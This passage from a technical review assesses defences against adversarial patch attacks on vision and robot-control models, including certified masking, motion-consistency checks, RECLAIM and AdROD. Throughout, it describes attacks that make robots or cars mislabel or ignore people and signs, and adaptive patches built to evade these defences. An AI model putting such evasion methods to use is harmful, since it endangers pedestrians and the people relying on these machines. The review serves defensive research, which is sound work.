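The second case covers pictures in which an attack has succeeded. The table compares MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of pictures for which MRCert can certify the original and every version of it with one patch added.

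| Patch width | Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified without a patch | Certified with or without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (0.5%) | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels (2%) | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures with 32-pixel patches, and the undefended classifier then mislabeled all of them. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% of the pictures and MRCert for 49.0%. But PatchCURE could not certify any of its answers, while MRCert certified the right label for 24.8% of the pictures. A machine could act on the certified answers with more confidence and slow down for the rest.

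A certificate from MRCert shows that a patch has not changed the classifier's label. If the classifier mislabels the original scene, MRCert can still certify the wrong label.

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds each. A car at 60 km/h travels 41 m in that time. The experiments used stored images and a classifier, so it is still unknown whether the method can work for a detector or on a moving machine.

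### Certificates for robot movements

The movements that a VLA model outputs change slightly whenever a mask covers part of the picture, so a defense cannot reasonably require them to match exactly. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) instead requires them to match within a tolerance. Several of these researchers also wrote *When Robots Obey the Patch*, which presents one of the attacks that CertVLA defends against.

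The software computes a movement A_i with mask i over the camera image, then a movement A_ij for every second mask j. It accepts A_i if

d(A_ij, A_i) / Q_ij ≤ τ for every j

where d measures the difference between two movements and Q_ij is close to the largest difference that this pair of masks caused in runs without an attack. One of the second masks must cover the patch. An accepted movement therefore lies within the tolerance of one that the model would compute with the patch erased. If every decision in a run passes, the whole run has a certificate, even if the patch moved between decisions.

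This certifies that the robot's movements are consistent within a tolerance, but it guarantees that the robot will complete its task only if movements within that tolerance always lead to success. A model whose movements vary a lot under masks also has a large Q_ij, so its certificate allows larger deviations. The proof does not limit how close the arm comes to a person.

The researchers set τ from runs without an attack, allowing up to half of them to go without a certificate. A lower limit would reject fewer clean runs but would require a wider tolerance.

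In simulation with patch attacks, the defended robots completed between 83.5% and 94% of tasks, depending on the model, and between 61.75% and 94% with a certificate throughout. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower limit for every possible patch, whereas Lu and colleagues counted certificates under particular attacks, so the figures are not comparable. A different patch could make more decisions fail the check, and the robot carries out an uncertified movement whenever one fails.

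CertVLA is the only one of these four defences that its designers tested on a physical machine. A robot arm with two cameras repeated a pick-and-place task ten times per condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six runs had a certificate. The difference between four and six could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.66), so the trial is weak evidence that the defence helps a real robot.

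The paper's main text gives no running time. One of its sensitivity tests used 64 masks, which would require at least 65 masked predictions per decision, and up to 4,160 if no movement passes. A robotic arm at a table can tolerate that delay more easily than a robot on a pavement.

### Attacks outside the stated limits

The main objection to these proofs is that an attacker can ignore the limits they assume, most clearly by wearing patterned clothing. A mask large enough to cover a patterned shirt and trousers also covers nearly all of the person, so these methods cannot certify robustness against the outfits that beat nine defences in the filmed test. Finer masks would not help, because covering the pattern would still leave too little of the person visible.

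Masking defenses can handle several patches by combining masks, but certifying against two patches with 36 masks means checking 58,905 sets of four masks as well as the smaller sets. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet pictures against one patch covering 2% of the image, and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects against two patches of 0.5% each placed on them. The defender also has to choose the maximum number of patches in advance, and a certificate for one patch doesn't cover two pedestrians who each wear half a pattern.

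The proofs cover some attacks that use projected light. They do not depend on what changed the pixels, so a small spot of light counts as a patch, but a beam that brightens half the scene does not. An ordinary print can also break the assumption that everything outside the patch stays the same. For instance, a bright poster can make the camera darken the whole picture, which tests on stored pictures cannot reveal.

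An engineer can at least check a stated limit. If a 75 cm stop sign spans the picture, a patch covering 2% of the picture corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm wide. The engineer can compare that with the stickers people might use and choose a larger limit, knowing how much lower the certified rate will be. PatchCleanser's was 20.5% for the 112-pixel patch, which corresponds to a sticker 37 cm wide. Defences without a proof have limits too, but their designers may learn of them only when an attack succeeds, as happened when researchers enlarged the patches against Feature Norm Clipping.

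The reply is convincing for road signs, where a small sticker or a strip of tape is a realistic attack and the sign fills most of the cropped picture. It is much less convincing for pedestrians. A pattern on their clothes can be larger than any mask that would leave them visible, and ObjectSeeker certified fewer than one object in four even against a single small patch on the body.

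## Defences that use time, movement and other sensors

A certificate covers one image, but a car or robot records continuous video. A pedestrian moves only a little between consecutive frames, and fairly predictably. As the machine moves, its camera records the scene from new angles, and its speed sensor supplies a measurement that no printed pattern can change. Software can compare the frames with one another and with the speed measurement, and treat any contradiction as a sign of an attack.

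### How long an attack has to last

Ordinary tracking already bridges short gaps in detection. According to *ControlLoc* (2024), an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames, or all but one, to affect a system with tracking. This threshold is too strict as a general rule. In the SysAdv simulations, patterns with lower success rates still made the car cross the line at some speeds, because the tracker hadn't picked up the sign in time. The 98% threshold makes more sense when a tracker with a long memory is already following the object.

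*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) turns persistence into an alarm. It gives each frame a score D_i and calculates

y = Π sgn(D_i − θ)

so that only a disturbance that outlasts the tracker's memory should count as an attack. Taken literally, the formula has a flaw, since two frames below the threshold θ give −1 × −1 = 1, the same as two frames above it. Counting consecutive frames would avoid this.

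*PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring perception software, offers a simpler rule that an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. The paper also notes that detectors often lose objects for a few frames without any attack, which is a problem for every method in this section. Camera movement also causes false alarms. If a robot turns at 30° per second and records 20 frames per second, everything in the image shifts by about 26 pixels per frame (with the 1,000-pixel focal length from earlier examples). A pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide then overlaps its previous box with an IoU of only 0.21. Unless the software corrects for the turn, every such pedestrian breaks the rule.

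### Does it move like a person?

PercepGuard, the system that Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, describe, checks an object's label against its movement. For example, a screen on the back of a van might make the car behind it label the van a person. At 40 mph this "person" stays in the middle of the picture, while a real pedestrian has a tall, narrow box that drifts towards the edge as the car approaches. PercepGuard feeds the boxes into a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state with every frame:

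g_i = R(b_i, g_(i−1))

Here b_i is the position, height and width of the box in frame i, and g_i summarises all the frames so far. A final layer converts g_i into a class, and the software raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's label. The network doesn't use the pixels, so the attacker's choice of a print, a screen or a projector makes no difference.

PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and 8% in the CARLA simulator. It could decide from five frames, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their test videos had five frames per second, so the five frames covered 0.8 seconds of movement. A pedestrian walks less than 25 cm in 0.17 seconds, and it's unclear whether the network could classify such a short movement.

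The table gives the share of attacks detected when a digital patch made the detector label a car as a person. The first two rows use BDD100K and the others use CARLA. In all but the first row, the attacker optimised the patch against PercepGuard as well as the detector.

| Data that PercepGuard uses | What the attacker falsifies | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Camera image, ignoring PercepGuard | 100% |
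| Boxes | Camera image | 85.7% |
| Boxes and two speeds | Camera image | 99.4% |
| Boxes and two speeds | Camera image and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Boxes and two speeds | Camera image and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Boxes and two speeds | All three | 72.7% |

These patches were large enough to cover the back of most cars. When the attacker could change more than half of the picture, as with a very strong projector, PercepGuard detected only 42% of attacks from the bounding boxes alone. In CARLA, it detected 97% when it also used the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to the car. The car's own speed is the more useful of the two because the relative speed already shows in how fast a box grows.

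For the physical test, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck, or projected patterns onto the truck from the car behind. People drove both vehicles, and PercepGuard analysed the recordings afterwards. It detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which the monitor showed pictures of people while both vehicles moved at 2 mph (3 km/h), a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Man and colleagues argue that a human driver could react in time at such speeds. That argument does not apply to a pavement robot, which also moves at about walking pace but has no driver.

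PercepGuard detected all the physical attacks optimised against it, but there may have been very few. The paper reports that 45.5% of these attempts using a monitor and 20% of those using a projector fooled the object detector, which could mean 5 of 11 and 1 of 5.

Other teams' results for PercepGuard are less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, built 147 sequences in which a detector labelled cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score on them was 0.781 (1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms), slightly below the rival's 0.812 to 0.834. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard against their umbrella attack on drones that follow people. It detected the basic attack well, but when the attack was designed to evade it, it raised an alarm in only 2.8% of cases, which is below its false-alarm rate on normal traffic. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory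 Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack shifts bounding boxes slightly without changing the label, which PercepGuard was not built to detect.

A hidden person is also outside its scope, because there is no box to check. Man and colleagues suggest using LiDAR to look for such people. They assume that an attacker doesn't deceive both sensors at once, but some of the solid objects described earlier do.

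### Size, texture and behaviour

Besides checking whether an object's movement fits its label, a defence can check whether the object has the parts that the label implies. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) do this in *VOGUES*, and report that an attacker who knows the defence needs changes to the image 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, estimate a three-dimensional box for each object and then collect evidence from its size and surface texture, its behaviour and its interactions with others. If a pattern makes the detector label a van a person, the vehicle behind it still follows it as it would follow a van. For size, PhySense uses Bayes' rule,

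P(class | size) = P(size | class) × P(class) / P(size)

with frequencies taken from labelled recordings. To take invented numbers, let 80% of objects be cars and 20% pedestrians, and let the estimated width lie between 1.6 and 2.0 m for 70% of cars and 1% of pedestrians. An object of this width is then a car with a probability of 99.6%. If 95% of the objects are pedestrians, as they might be outside a stadium, the probability falls to 79%, so frequencies from ordinary roads could mislead the software in a crowd.

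PhySense links interacting objects in a graph and looks for the set of labels that best fits all the evidence, so it can correct a wrong label as well as report it. Yu and colleagues report that it recognised and corrected more than 99% of misclassified objects. They tested it on two driving datasets, in the CARLA simulator and in road tests with a Tesla Model 3, using printed, displayed and projected patterns. They describe it as "not bulletproof" against attackers who know how it works. On their project website, they report a slight drop in performance when objects cover one another, and an average change in the car's path of less than 3 cm in each direction with PhySense running.

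Before the researchers ran parts of the work in parallel, the main steps of the first implementation took about 70 milliseconds, half of it for texture. The time also depends on the scene, since five people form 10 pairs that might interact and 30 people form 435. According to the paper, densely connected scenes are difficult for this kind of reasoning.

### Moving to look again

In active viewing, a machine moves to a place where a suspected pattern should fail. The T-shirt made by Xu and colleagues worked much less often from 30° to the side. If the wearer is 4 m away and keeps facing the same way, a robot can reach that angle by moving 2.3 m sideways, which takes just over two seconds at 1 m/s. At 10 m, it must move 5.8 m. A drone can do this easily and a delivery robot sometimes can, but a car in its lane cannot. If the clothes have a pattern on all sides, the machine would need a larger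 change of angle, and the pattern might still work.

The machine also needs a cue that shows where to inspect again, such as a track that suddenly ends or a LiDAR echo with no matching box in the camera image. If the detector has never reported the wearer, its output provides no such cue.

These distances come from geometry and a test with a fixed pattern of movement, so they don't show how well a robot would choose its next viewpoint. Moving sideways through a crowd also adds a risk of hitting somebody, possibly the person the camera has missed.

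### Feeding a robot's attention back into the defence

A robot arm gets new views as it works, and *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect VLA models. It looks for image regions that hold the model's attention for a long time. The arm and gripper also hold attention for good reason, so *RECLAIM* calculates their position in the image from the joint angles and discounts the attention there.

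It then tries nine edits on up to five suspicious regions, such as covering the region in grey, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. The model processes each edited picture, and the edit receives the score

J = (m₀ − m) / m₀ + 0.3 × ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

where m₀ and m are the shares of attention on the region before and after the edit, ΔH is the reduction in the model's uncertainty about its next movement, and s is a scale set on normal pictures. If an edit cuts the region's share from 20% to 5%, the first term is 0.75. The second can never add more than 0.3. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit leaves the attention on the rest of the picture much the same. The software keeps the best edit for up to 20 control steps, then compares it with new candidates and with earlier choices.

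The table shows the share of simulated runs that the model OpenVLA completed. Each row with a patch covers 240 runs, and the row without one covers 80.

| In the picture | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial patch with its pixels scrambled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial patch (UADA) | 0% | 52.9% |
| Patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 0% | 54.6% |
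| Adversarial patch (UPA) | 8.8% | 38.3% |

The recovery is large for a method that needs no training. The paper's abstract also reports 95%, but this is the share of tasks in which at least one of six runs succeeded. On another model, NORA, the completion rate under attack rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

When either harmless square was in view, the defence lowered the completion rate by more than eight percentage points, and by 25 points on the longest tasks. This drawback matters in public places, where bold posters and clothes are common.

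Decisions took 549 milliseconds on average, about twice as long as with the undefended model. Most steps took 263 milliseconds, while each full check, normally every twentieth step, took 5.9 seconds. A robot arm at a table can wait that long, but a robot moving at 1 m/s during the check would travel almost six metres using old information.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM only in simulation, and none of the attacks was optimised with knowledge of it. The patch stayed at the same position in the image throughout each run, even as the scene changed. This helps RECLAIM, which stores the location of its last edit. Without this stored location, the completion rate fell from 52.9% to 4.2%. A print on a passer-by's shirt would move across the image, so the stored edit might soon cover the wrong place.

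### New detectors for every frame

An attacker normally optimises a pattern against a fixed network. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, take that fixed target away by generating new detectors from random numbers for each frame. A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces small changes to the weights Θ of an ordinary detector:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights and the chosen width of four, they together contain 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

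The software uses the same random numbers to choose how it shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image. Each generated detector learns to recognise objects in images shuffled in its own way, while the shuffling breaks up the attacker's pattern. On photographs of stop signs with a digital patch, changing only the weights lowered the attack success rate (the share of frames with the sign missed, mislabelled or badly located) from 72.8% to 61.3%. Shuffling alone, with detectors trained for it, lowered the rate to 49.8%, and combining the two lowered it to 19.5%.

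Running many detectors is slow. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, one detector processed 66.9 frames per second and a group of ten processed 5.4. At 40 km/h, a car travels 17 cm between frames with one detector and 2.1 m with ten. Wu and colleagues therefore built two versions.

AdROD-I runs all ten detectors continuously. A patch seldom fools all of them equally, so the software keeps the high-confidence boxes and some low-confidence boxes on which the detectors strongly disagree. AdROD-II normally runs only the ordinary detector, at 68.7 frames per second, and tracks each object. If an object vanishes without its box first shrinking, the software predicts where it should be. After three consecutive misses, it starts the generated detectors one at a time and stops once they have found every missing object. AdROD-II averaged 13.9 frames per second during the outdoor attack.

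At 20 frames per second, three misses take 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m. Starting the defence after one miss instead of three lowered the attack success rate in the outdoor test from 5.8% to 3.3%, but almost every momentary detection failure then triggered it. Waiting for five misses raised the success rate to 7.9%.

| Test | No defence | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
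| Printed stop-sign patch, outdoors, from 20 m to 1 m | 0–100%, depending on distance | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Vehicle at 20 km/h, patch made at high resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Vehicle at 20 km/h, patch made at low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Digital rectangular patch on people | 68.5% | 17.2% | Not tested |
| Digital square patch on people | 58.7% | 8.8% | Not tested |

In the outdoor test, the patch had no effect until the camera was within 12 m. This helps AdROD-II, which has to track an object before it can detect that the object has disappeared. But a car at 40 km/h needs about 10 m to stop, so even an undefended one might have recognised the sign in time.

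The recordings at 20 km/h came from a third party's vehicle security challenge. The camera had a wider view, so the sign appeared smaller in the video. AdROD still got about a third of frames wrong in three of the four results. The published rates are multiples of 1/29 for one patch and 1/32 for the other, which suggests that each recording provided only about three seconds of video at 10 frames per second.

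Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching an altered stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. Without a defence, the car failed to stop more often as its speed rose. With AdROD-I, it always stopped. With AdROD-II, it always stopped at speeds up to 35 km/h but occasionally failed at 40 km/h, because AdROD-II had too few frames to start tracking the sign. These runs used 20 camera frames per second, far more than AdROD-I achieved on the small computer. At 5 to 10 frames per second, the car still always stopped with AdROD-I, but with AdROD-II it missed more stops at 40 km/h.

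The adaptive tests, on digital images, gave the attacker access to everything except the random numbers in use. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who ignored the defence. But when the attacker optimised against ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch became weaker even against the ordinary detector. The harder task may have made the optimisation less effective, so a better method might still find a stronger patch.

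### What happens in a crowd

People in a crowd constantly block one another from view. AdROD-II assumes that a harmless disappearance is gradual, but two people 50 cm wide who walk past each other, each at 1.4 m/s, go from no overlap to complete overlap in 0.18 seconds. That is three or four frames at 20 frames per second, and fewer than two at 10. Non-maximum suppression can also delete a visible person's box in a single frame, without the box shrinking first, when somebody stands close by.

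The generated detectors can't find a person who is entirely hidden from the camera, so all ten would run. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the speed would then fall to about five frames per second until the software stopped searching and issued a warning. On a busy crossing this might happen every few seconds, and the triggered version would lose much of its advantage. This is an inference from the design, since the published tests don't include a crowd.

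AdROD-II's trigger could also miss the attack that matters most to pedestrians. If someone in adversarial clothes steps out from behind another person and the detector has never found them, AdROD-II has no track of them, so there is no lost track to set off the trigger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest also running the generated detectors at regular intervals.

PercepGuard's measured false-alarm rate stayed around 5% per object in scenes with an average of one to five objects. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23% with five people in view and 64% with twenty. Frequent occlusion would probably raise the rate per person, because it changes the shape of the boxes that PercepGuard uses to recognise a person.

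An attacker can also exploit the time it takes to process extra tracks. *TrackShield* (2026) deals with attacks that flood the tracker with false detections until it can no longer finish within the 33 to 100 milliseconds available per frame. Its defence limits the number of new tracks and removes tracks that are young or poorly matched. In a crowd, a pedestrian who has just come into view also has a young track, so such limits would need testing with real people before a robot could rely on them.

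### Whether slowing down is safe

Because alarms can be false, Man and colleagues recommend warning the planner instead of telling it to ignore the object. When only the label is in doubt, the planner can avoid the object whatever it is, often without stopping.

Losing track of a person is harder to handle than losing track of a sign. Most of the production cars described earlier keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, which works because signs don't move. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 1.4 m of their last detected position after one second, and within 2.8 m after two. On a pavement 3 m wide, a robot that avoided everywhere the pedestrian could be would soon have no way past.

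Slowing down shortens the braking distance. With hard braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 5.8 m to stop from 30 km/h but 1.4 m from 15 km/h. Slowing down also gives the detector more frames for every metre travelled. But at low speed, movement is weaker evidence of what an object is, as PercepGuard's two misses at 2 mph show. A machine that slowed down after an alarm could stop detecting the contradiction that triggered it, so it shouldn't treat the end of the alarm as proof that the danger has passed.

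Stopping completely also has risks. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and a stationary robot makes people step around it, perhaps into the road. A robot that meets 30 new people a minute and raises a false alarm for 5% of them would average three false alarms every two minutes. If it stopped for five seconds each time, it would spend an eighth of its time standing still, and anyone who knew how to trigger the alarm could keep it stopped.

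A more practical response might be to slow down and leave more room after any alarm, and to stop only if another sensor detects an obstacle. That would avoid many needless stops, but the system would then rely on the other sensor to detect anyone the camera missed.
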